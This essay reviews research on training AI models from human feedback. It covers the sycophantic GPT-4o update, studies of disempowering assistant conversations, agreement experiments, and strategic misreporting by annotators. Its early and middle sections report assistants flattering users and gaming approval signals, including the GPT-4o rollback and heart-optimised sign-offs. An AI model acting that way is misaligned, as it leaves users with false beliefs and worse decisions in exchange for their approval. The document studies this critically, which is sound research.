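Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, a small trial with real users. The good A/B result was unsurprising, because the test tracked approval and usage, which were much the same as what the new reward signal had trained the model to obtain. The test could confirm that the training had pleased users, but it wasn't an independent check on whether pleasing them was good for them.

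Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. When it had to choose, OpenAI relied on users' measurable approval rather than the testers' vague unease.

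The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and let users choose among several default personalities. A few days later, it committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

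Some evidence suggests that the next generation of models behaved differently. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with top-voted Reddit advice in two studies with 210 participants. They ranked the models' advice higher overall, and GPT-4o outperformed its successor GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Anderson and colleagues note that users who had complained about too much affirmation complained again when ChatGPT became cold. A developer who makes an assistant less sycophantic should therefore expect some ratings to fall, and should decide beforehand how much that counts against the change.

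### Approval of potentially disempowering conversations

The GPT-4o case is a single update, and OpenAI did not publish how often users approved of answers that were bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a closely related question in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions go against those values.

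Transcripts rarely show what somebody's values are, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to lead to one of these outcomes. It takes three forms:

- **Reality distortion potential:** the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for instance by assuring the programmer that his manager is plotting to get rid of him.
- **Value judgment distortion potential:** the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, as the programmer would if he asked it to decide whether he owes his team any loyalty.
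- **Action distortion potential:** the user hands over actions that ought to express their values, for instance by sending a resignation letter that the assistant wrote without changing a word.

An assistant can have the potential to harm users without harming them. Sharma and colleagues point out that doctors have this potential too, because they control prescriptions and shape how patients understand their own health.

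The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300, and the other two forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. These rates are rough. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95 per cent of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

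Sharma and colleagues analyzed approval using a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This pattern held for all three forms and was consistent across subject areas.

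The researchers also looked for signs that this potential had been realized. Approval was again above average when a transcript suggested that the user had come to hold a false belief. It was far below average when the user appeared to have acted or made a judgment against their own values. In some of these conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition.

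Part of this contrast comes from the method. The classifier often recognised misaligned actions by users' expressions of regret, and users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The result for false beliefs is more informative, because people who don't realise they have been misled won't complain about it. In the larger sample, most users who had adopted a distorted belief continued to believe it. Ratings can therefore reveal this kind of harm only if the user notices it and then returns to rate the conversation.

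The study can't show that users approved because of the disempowering parts. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer. People who write warmly to an assistant may both defer to it more and press thumbs-up more readily, whatever it says. Sharma and colleagues make a more modest argument that seems right. If users had noticed the disempowerment potential and disliked it, they should have rated these conversations lower, and they didn't.

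Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass this tendency on to an assistant. They wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering responses and sampled 32 responses to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A second model labelled every response as disempowering or not. The researchers then picked the response that the reward model scored highest from increasingly large sets of candidates. The share of disempowering responses among those picked would have risen with the number of candidates if the reward model had favoured them, but it hardly changed.

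The reward model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did not show the strong tendency to favor disempowering responses that the raw thumbs ratings suggest, which is mildly reassuring. But it didn't discourage those responses either, so selecting responses by its scores would not correct an assistant that already gave them.

The labels also need careful interpretation. A direct answer to a question about values could count as disempowering, while sending the question back to the user did not. But if the nurse has put off her decision for months, she may need a direct answer such as "take the job at the day clinic". The second model also sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "you know best".

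### Experiments with agreeable assistants

Experiments can provide the comparison missing from the Claude data by randomly assigning people to different answers. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,405 participants in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight turns. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed participants' average ratings on seven-point scales.

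| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants who received affirming replies also said they were more likely to come back with similar questions. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read affirming ones.

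These experiments have no neutral condition, so they can't separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of criticism. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. In a test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The outcomes differ from those Cheng and colleagues measured, so the results don't contradict each other. Still, some of the differences in the table may have arisen because disapproving replies made people doubt themselves.

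Ibrahim and colleagues' main experiment lasted three weeks and included 1,364 people. Some had no assigned assistant, while the rest had twelve conversations with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations were about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants rated the sycophantic assistant as more helpful, and felt better and more understood after talking to it.

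Over the same three weeks, they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), a small difference of 0.20 standard deviations. The amount of time they spent with other people did not change relative to the neutral group. They also became more inclined to take personal problems to the assistant. The gap between this inclination and their inclination to ask close friends and family was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) narrower than in the neutral group. General mood and emotional well-being did not differ between the assistants.

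In a separate experiment, another 500 people each had a short conversation with all three kinds of assistant, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. Most of them (54.6 per cent) chose the sycophantic assistant. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the rest to say it gave the most useful advice. A developer who pooled these choices and kept only the most popular assistant would give a sycophantic one to everybody, including the 45 per cent who preferred another kind.

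People can also accept advice that does not improve their lives. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the control group. But their well-being was no better than the control group's.

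The null result is weaker evidence against AI advice than it may appear, because twenty minutes is a short intervention and a general measure of well-being could easily miss a real improvement in someone's working hours. Talking about problems also temporarily lowered people's well-being, which suggests that a developer who relied on immediate feelings could mistake a useful but uncomfortable conversation for a failure. Personalisation seemed to help a little. When GPT-4o had details about the user, 77.7 per cent of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it had none, and they later reported higher well-being than those whose advice wasn't personalised.

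People may rate an adviser highly even if its advice doesn't affect what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

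Ratings may also change because people get used to an assistant. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, asked 992 people to discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. People's ratings of its competence, its usefulness and how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any personal information about them. A rising score from a regular user is therefore poor evidence that the assistant has learned what that user needs.

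The experiments give strong evidence that people like agreement, but much weaker evidence that it does them lasting harm. Most of the measured harm was in people's judgments and intentions just after a conversation, and the longest trial ran for three weeks.

### Asking again later

If immediate ratings come too early, a developer could ask again after days or weeks. The programmer might withdraw his approval after seeing his bank statement, and a later rating would record the change. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95 per cent of their participants until the follow-up, so the method is feasible with recruited participants. Ordinary users have less reason to answer, and those whose lives have gone badly may be the hardest to reach.

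Even a complete set of delayed answers from users would miss harms that people never notice. Someone who adopted a false belief in December may still be grateful for it in March. It would also be hard to tell which of the assistant's responses helped or harmed the programmer, because by then talking to his wife, sleeping badly and perhaps getting a pay rise could also have affected him.

The effect on social satisfaction shows how weak such a signal can be. If satisfaction follows a bell curve and the groups differ by 0.20 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group will be more satisfied than one from the sycophantic group only about 56 per cent of the time. A developer who used pairs of later outcomes as comparisons would be training on nearly random data. That difference built up over twelve conversations, so a single answer would presumably have a much smaller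 effect.

Randomised trials deal with this by averaging. With about 390 people in each group, a trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Later outcomes are therefore a practical way to compare two versions of an assistant before launch, but this is a different task from scoring millions of individual responses, and the result would still be an average over users.

### Training for later outcomes

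Anderson and colleagues want to use later outcomes to train assistants as well as to test them. They suggest starting with voluntary follow-ups and established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, and using the results for training only after researchers have validated them. Because later outcomes provide only a weak signal, they also describe three kinds of training data, in order of increasing cost.

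The easiest measure to collect at scale is a set of features that psychologists associate with well-being and that a grader can see in a single response, such as an invitation to consider another person's perspective. A response to the programmer would score well if it sympathised with his bad week without endorsing his plan. But an assistant could learn to produce these features mechanically, for example by adding a paragraph about how the manager might feel to every answer, whether or not it helped anyone.

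A more expensive option is a model that predicts, from part of a conversation, how things will eventually turn out. Developers could collect follow-ups from a few thousand people, train the model on them, and use its predictions as rewards for everyone else's conversations. Any fault in the follow-ups would carry over to the predictions. If users who still hold false beliefs report that all is well, the model will learn to predict good outcomes from conversations that mislead people.

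The most resource-intensive option is to compare whole conversations by their later results and prefer those that led to less regret or greater clarity. Anderson and colleagues use the example of somebody who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once. If the assistant gives it every few days for two months, it can keep the person from facing the situation, but no rating of a single answer would penalise it.

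With any of these methods, the developer still has to choose which outcome to aim for. Measures of regret, life satisfaction and progress towards a goal can conflict, and people can lower their regret by never thinking about a decision again. Training can also raise a well-being score without helping anyone, as it did with thumbs ratings. A well-being score measures something closer to what matters, but it arrives slowly, so mistakes would take longer to discover.

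Checking whether advice worked also intrudes on users' privacy, because the developer has to find out what happened in their jobs, marriages and health. Anderson and colleagues reply that the follow-ups should be voluntary and minimal. They add that developers already optimise for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anybody checking how.

### Written principles

A developer could also train a model on written principles, such as the one in Anthropic's January 2026 constitution about what a person would endorse on reflection. When a model ranks two responses by this standard, the ranking doesn't depend on the user's mood at the time, and the developer can use it immediately.

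The GPT-4o update was sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time, which shows that a written principle alone can't be relied on to prevent it. The outcome depended on how much the principle influenced training compared with the other signals, and on whether anyone tested for sycophancy before launch. Sharma and colleagues' sample of Claude conversations comes from the month before Anthropic published its constitution, so it can't show whether the constitution has made a difference.

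An assistant applying a principle also has to work out what it implies for the person asking. To judge what the programmer would endorse on reflection, the assistant needs to know about his savings, which his message doesn't mention. Even if the principle leads the assistant to ask about them, he has to supply the answer.

### An opt-in mode

Anderson and colleagues propose that developers keep serving immediate preferences by default and offer at least one widely available mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them when it matters. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. It would also watch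 for patterns across a conversation, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs of lost sleep, and respond by slowing down or naming the pattern.

The people who would benefit most might never turn the mode on. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude from their choice experiment that offering a range of styles is unlikely to be enough, because most people picked the sycophantic one. But their participants were choosing which unlabelled assistant to keep talking to, a few minutes after describing a personal problem. Someone who reads a description of "coach" at a calm moment is making a different decision, probably one closer to a considered preference. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether clear information about an assistant's style would change what people choose.

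The freedom to switch creates another problem. The programmer may choose the coach in the afternoon and go back to the concierge at one in the morning, when he is acting on impulse (the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues model in feeds). A developer could make any switch take effect the next day. This would protect the programmer's calmer decision, but it would also mean refusing what he asks for at one in the morning.

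### Who may overrule a user's approval

All these proposals allow answers to be judged by something other than immediate approval, which critics can fairly call paternalistic. The programmer is an adult who read the answer and liked it. A developer that trains its assistant to tell him something else is putting its judgment about his life above his own, though it knows him only from a few messages. Developers also have commercial interests, so their view of what is good for users deserves some suspicion.

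Some users say they value affirmation. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming answers as emotional support, and they argue against eliminating sycophancy altogether. Other users in the same discussions compared their reliance on ChatGPT's validation to an addiction. The favourable posts are themselves a form of approval, whose reliability as evidence of welfare is in dispute. But dismissing them requires a reason to think that these particular people are wrong about themselves, and small average effects in a general population don't provide one.

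Developers accused of paternalism can correctly reply that training on approval isn't neutral either. A developer that rewards whatever users immediately like has also decided what to promote, and that decision affects people too. This shows that developers can't avoid choosing, but it doesn't entitle them to choose against a user's wishes.

Another answer is to leave the authority with the user but consult them at a better time. If the programmer regrets the advice in March, a developer that learns from his regret is following his judgment rather than its own. This works well when people come to regret something, but less well when they never discover the mistake. Franklin and colleagues' objection still applies, since some people think their calm later self is the one that is wrong.

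An assistant can also give users facts without telling them what to value. If it points out how few weeks the programmer could pay rent without a salary, he is still free to quit. Sharma and colleagues found that reality distortion potential came mostly from assistants validating what users already believed, and only rarely from fabrication. Assistants could therefore reduce much of it by not confirming claims about things they cannot know, such as what the manager secretly thinks. Developers don't need a theory of the good life to train assistants to do this. They still influence users through the facts they train an assistant to mention, but that influence is easier to defend and easier for users to reject.

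Sharma and colleagues largely agree with the critics of paternalism about values. They hold that people have to discover their own values, and that an assistant risks disempowering users if it substitutes its judgment for theirs, even with good intentions. They make an exception for people in acute crisis, whose immediate safety should come first. On this view, an assistant should help the nurse work out what she wants instead of telling her. But if she asked for a straight answer and the assistant keeps returning the question to her, she could reasonably find that as paternalistic as a lecture.

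Anderson and colleagues rely mainly on consent, through a mode that users choose, understand and can leave. They concede that defaults, labels and interface design would still steer people, and say that somebody should audit these too. They also want assistants to offer emotional support without endorsing everything the user believes, which might satisfy many people in the Reddit discussions.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a warm tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, so a developer could probably keep the warmth and still get the benefit of removing unearned agreement. But Ibrahim and colleagues gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone, and people still felt best understood by the one that agreed with them. This suggests that an assistant that agreed less readily would leave some users feeling less understood, however kindly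 it spoke. If the programmer knew all of this and still preferred the assistant that took his side, a developer would have little ground to overrule him under an informed-desire theory of welfare, but might have more under an objective-list theory that includes true beliefs.

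## Misreported and strategic feedback

A developer has to rely on what people report, whether it asks for their approval immediately or months later. Some reports are honest mistakes, and some are deliberate attempts to change what the assistant does. Even accurate reports can mislead if the people who send them aren't typical users. Collecting more feedback reduces random error, but it doesn't correct false reports or make the sample more representative.

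### Honest mistakes

Researchers can estimate how often people contradict themselves by asking the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about people, ten participants judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68 per cent of cases.

That figure could mean that people have a usual preference on every pair and express it 80 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It could also mean that they have a firm preference on 36 per cent of pairs and choose more or less at random on the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 is also 0.68. Asking each person several more times would reveal their preferences in the first case, but not in the second, where they have no preference on most pairs. The researchers found that "slightly better" judgments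 were too inconsistent and used only the "much better" ones to test their models. They had already discarded 151 of the 972 original judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

People also misreport to influence how others see them. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which people without an opinion answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to surveys substantially changes the distribution of answers. An annotator who must choose between two answers about quitting a job has no such option, and may pick the cautious one because it looks responsible.

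A developer can largely cancel the effect of presentation order by randomising which response comes first. The effect of annotators' wish to look responsible is harder to remove, because it probably biases most of them in the same direction, and averaging their answers doesn't cancel a shared bias.

One remedy is to discard inconsistent annotators, but this can change the results a great deal. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent annotators were therefore not just adding random noise around everyone else's average. The remaining ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since some people may be inconsistent because they see both sides of a hard question. A consistency filter would also keep anyone who lied consistently.

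### Who leaves feedback

Most users of assistants never rate anything. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often 372 Google developers used the thumbs buttons in an internal coding assistant. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) counted messages in which users expressed approval. By contrast, *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports that 11 study participants gave feedback on an assistant for analysing genetic data.

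| Source | Feedback | How common it was |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Heart on a Meta AI message | About 0.1% of messages |
| Nam and colleagues | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* | Approval in the user's own words | 1.25% of user messages |
| *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* | Feedback on a completed analysis | 96 submissions for 111 conversations |

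The genomics figure probably understates how many analyses received feedback, because one analysis could take several conversations. People evidently give feedback when they have agreed to take part in a study. In ordinary use they have little reason to interrupt their work to do so, and satisfied users often end the conversation without giving any.

Low rating rates would do little harm if the people who rated were typical of all users. Suppose 10,000 people receive an answer and 9,000 of them are satisfied. If 0.5 per cent of the satisfied people and 5 per cent of the dissatisfied people rate it, the developer gets 45 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. Only 47 per cent of the ratings are positive, although 90 per cent of users were satisfied. With ten million users, the percentage of positive ratings would be more precise but still about 47.

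The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often send one as a friendly way to end a chat. Users rarely reward a refusal, even an appropriate one. At Google, about 7 per cent of users' written turns expressed negative sentiment and 1 per cent expressed positive sentiment. A developer would therefore get a different impression of its users from hearts than from the tone of their messages.

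Comparing two versions of an assistant avoids some of this bias, but only if the same kinds of people rate both versions for the same reasons. Training can change who rates and why. In live tests, the version that Han and colleagues trained most heavily for hearts raised the rate of hearts by 28 per cent. They also found that training too hard for hearts could produce repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Such a sign-off can prompt a heart from someone who would otherwise have left without rating, even though the advice before it is no better.

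The problem with a particular user is usually that the developer has no ratings from her at all. If the nurse never rates a response, the developer has to guess her preferences from those of people who do, and it can't tell from their ratings whether she resembles them.

### Reporting an 8 as a 10

A person gives strategic feedback when they misstate their view to change what the system does. Unlike a mistake, this misstatement depends on how they believe the system will use the feedback.

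Suppose five users share an assistant, and the developer asks each of them how blunt it should be on a scale from 1 to 10. They want settings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8. If the developer uses the mean, honest reports give a setting of 4. The user who wants 8 can raise the mean to 4.4 by reporting 10 instead. This moves the setting closer to what that user wants and further from what everyone else wants.

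The other users can respond by misreporting too. The reports could settle at 1, 1, 1, 7 and 10, where nobody gains by changing their report. The mean is still 4, as it was when everyone was honest, so the shared setting is unchanged. But all five reports are false, and a developer who used them to personalise the assistant would get every user wrong.

Using the median, the middle report, removes the incentive to misreport. The median is 3 when everyone is honest and stays at 3 if the last user reports 10. Users can move it only by reporting a number on the other side of it from the one they want, which moves it further from what they want. For example, if the user who wants 2 reports 5, the median rises to 4.

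A rule like this is strategyproof, meaning that no participant gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median has this property when the options lie along a single line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked. Each person must have one favourite setting and like other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. (With an even number of users, the developer must also fix in advance which of the two middle reports to use.)

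Not all preferences have this shape. Suppose the other four users report 1, 1, 6 and 6, and the fifth user prefers 10, would accept 1 and hates anything in between. If the fifth user honestly reports 10, the median is 6, which that user hates. Falsely reporting 1 makes the median 1.

### The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, explains why some such restriction is necessary. It applies to rules that choose one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If people may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always chooses the same person's favourite.

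The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the median when preferences are single-peaked, because that restriction rules out some rankings. It also does not apply to a majority vote between two options, because only two options can win. Annotators therefore have no reason to lie when comparing two responses if the developer uses the comparison only to choose between them. But reward models combine many comparisons into one set of scores, so a false answer about one pair can affect the result for another.

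Suppose five annotators compare every pair of three responses: find another job first (A), hand in notice now (B), and take a month's leave (C). Three annotators rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. With ample data, standard reward-model training ranks responses by how many comparisons they win. A wins 8, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who favour B pretend to prefer C to A, A wins only 6, B still wins 7 and C wins 2. B now comes first, although the two misreported only their preference between A and C.

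### Strategyproof training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one annotator can exploit MaxMin-RLHF, which trains an assistant to maximise the utility of the worst-off group, although that principle might seem to protect people from manipulation by others. In the paper's counterexample, each response has two features, which could represent practical detail and warmth. Response a scores 0.5 on both, while response b scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. The first annotator cares only about detail, and the second gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

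| | Response a | Response b |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator's true utility | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second annotator's true utility | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| First annotator's utility according to the false report | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower of the two after the false report | 0 | 0.375 |

With honest reports, the system chooses response a. The first annotator then claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, reporting weights of 1 and −1. Response a now appears worthless to them, so the system chooses b to protect them. Their utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second annotator's falls from 0.5 to 0.375. (An assistant that could choose at random would give b four times in seven, and the first annotator would still gain.)

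Maximising average utility is also vulnerable to strategic feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a population in which almost everyone mildly prefers one response, while a single annotator benefits very slightly from another, which also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about. The annotator claims to care about this feature as strongly as the system allows. This claim narrowly outweighs everyone else's preferences combined, and average utility falls almost to zero. More generally, small groups can distort a shared model through their feedback.

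Completely preventing manipulation can lower average utility. The researchers use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with $k$ annotators, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the highest possible average utility, or a fifth with five annotators. Under a dictatorship, the worst case occurs when the dictator's favourite response is useless to the other four, although another response would suit all five almost perfectly. This loss doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and it is separate from distortion, which arises even when everybody is honest.

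Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by restricting the kinds of problem it covers. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights on the features from that person's comparisons alone.
2. Calculate a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across annotators, allowing for every combination of plausible weights.
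4. Choose the assistant that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The key assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently, so that adding warmth never reduces brevity. The best assistant then has as much as possible of each feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of each feature with a negative one. The method amounts to a separate majority vote on every feature. A user who claims to value warmth at 100 rather than 1 doesn't change the result, because only the sign of the median matters.

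If the developer knew the weights that annotators reported exactly, honesty would always be their best policy. In practice it has to estimate them, and an estimation error can change the sign of a median, which leaves a small incentive to lie. The incentive shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the loss in average utility is at most about

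$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when the comparisons say less about the features of the best assistant. The first term is the price of using medians instead of averages, and it falls as more people take part. The second is the cost of estimating everyone's weights, and it rises with the number of people unless each of them also makes many more comparisons.

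The first term can vanish only if the median approaches the average as the population grows, which happens in symmetric populations but not in all others. In the earlier example, 70 per cent of people mildly prefer A and 30 per cent strongly prefer B, so the median favours A and the average favours B, however many people take part. A median rule would prevent the 30 per cent from exaggerating, but it would also leave out how strongly they really feel.

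The assumption that features are independent is doubtful for assistants too, since warmer replies are usually longer. The method also needs many comparisons from each annotator, labelled to show who made them. Paid annotators can provide these, but ordinary users mostly can't, because they rate well under 1 per cent of what they read.

### Charging people for their influence

Another approach keeps the outcome that honest reports would produce and penalises lying. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask annotators to divide 100 per cent between two answers instead of picking one. In their example, one annotator honestly favours the first answer 60–40, and everybody else's honest opinion is 20–80. The system takes the lowest percentage that anyone gave each answer, here 20 and 40, and rescales the two to add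 up to 100, which gives about 33–67. If the first annotator reports roughly 87–13 instead, the lowest percentages become 20 and 13, and the result is 60–40, which matches that annotator's true opinion.

Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism from auction theory, in which each person pays for the harm their report does to everyone else. The system chooses the outcome with the smallest total distance from all the reports. It then charges each person by how much closer the outcome could have been to the other people's reports without that person's report.

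The five users who want settings of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 show why this works. If the harm to each user is the square of the distance between the setting they want and the one they get, the best shared setting is the mean. Without the last user, the other four would get a setting of 3, and their total harm would be 2.

| Last user's report | Shared setting | Harm to the other four | Charge | Last user's own harm | Harm plus charge |
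|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (honest) | 4 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 9.84 | 7.84 | 12.96 | 20.8 |

The false report still gets this user a better setting, but the higher charge outweighs the benefit. No other report leaves the user better off than the honest one.

In a consumer product, the developer would have to charge people in money or something else they value, know how much of it offsets a given amount of dissatisfaction, and stop users from opening several accounts. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company such as OpenAI could build them into its annotators' pay. The second idea seems workable because annotators already have contracts and pay. Ordinary users give few ratings, and charging them for a thumbs-down would probably stop most of those.

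The charges would also fall mainly on people with unusual preferences. If all five users are honest, the one who wants 8 pays the most, 4 units, even though the shared assistant serves that user worst. The one who wants 2 pays 1 unit, those who want 3 pay a quarter of a unit each, and the one who wants 4 pays nothing.

### Evidence that people act strategically

These mechanisms are needed only if people sometimes think about what a system does with their feedback. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do, using a custom music player. The researchers recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. The player always chose songs at random, and the researchers varied only what they told people about the algorithm.

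Before the second session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. They told a control group nothing about how the algorithm worked. Participants in the "likes" group rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 in the "listening time" group.

This difference might only mean that people did what they thought the researchers wanted. But the researchers also told a random half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and told the rest that the study was about the general population's tastes. Those expecting recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and used the player's other controls, which no instructions had mentioned, 6.9 more times. They also spent less time on each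 song, apparently giving up some enjoyment to teach the algorithm more.

The experiment is strong evidence that people adapt their feedback to how they think a system will use it, but weaker evidence that they lie, because someone who rates more songs may rate them all sincerely. Direct evidence of false ratings comes from a survey afterwards, in which the researchers asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47 per cent described behaving strategically on real platforms, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the question was leading and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47 per cent.

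The participants' reasons show that a false rating need not be hostile. One participant clicked "like" on a song they hated in order to hear more music by similar bands. They misreported their opinion of the song but gave the platform fairly accurate information about their taste in music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones. Some browsed privately or kept several accounts so that a passing interest wouldn't affect their recommendations.

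Cen and colleagues point out that users' strategic behavior makes it risky to compare feedback collected under different algorithms. If a new algorithm gets more likes, users may be enjoying its recommendations, or they may be trying to correct the algorithm by liking whatever comes closest to what they want. A trial comparing two versions of an assistant could have the same problem.

Music recommendations may be a poor guide to assistants, though, because a listener can communicate with the algorithm only through a few buttons, while someone who wants blunter answers from an assistant can ask for them. There is some evidence of insincere feedback to assistants. Han and colleagues describe the reactions of Meta AI users as occasionally adversarial. They left such examples in the training data on heart reactions and relied on a separate safety reward to limit the damage, but did not report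 how common the examples were.

### Whether personalisation removes the incentive

If each of the five users had a separate assistant, the one who wants a setting of 8 could report 8 and get it. Exaggerating would only make the assistant too blunt. Personalisation also removes a political motive, because someone who wants to spread an opinion can't do so by rating answers that only they will see.

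This argument assumes that the developer uses each person's feedback for that person alone, but personalised reward models generally learn shared directions from everyone's pooled comparisons. Park and colleagues' own personalised models do the same. Many methods also rely on the population's preferences when they have little data about a user. Suppose an assistant uses a setting halfway between the user's report and the other four users' average report of 3. The user who wants 8 gets 5.5 by being honest and 6.5 by reporting 10. This user exaggerates only to counteract the averaging, but the false report also enters the pooled data and changes the estimates for other people.

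Cen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Haupt and others in which recommender users accentuate how they differ from other groups, which particularly affects minorities. People with common tastes can rely on the system's default guess, but those with unusual tastes have to overstate their preferences to avoid being mistaken for someone else. Their feedback may therefore be the least accurate record of what they want.

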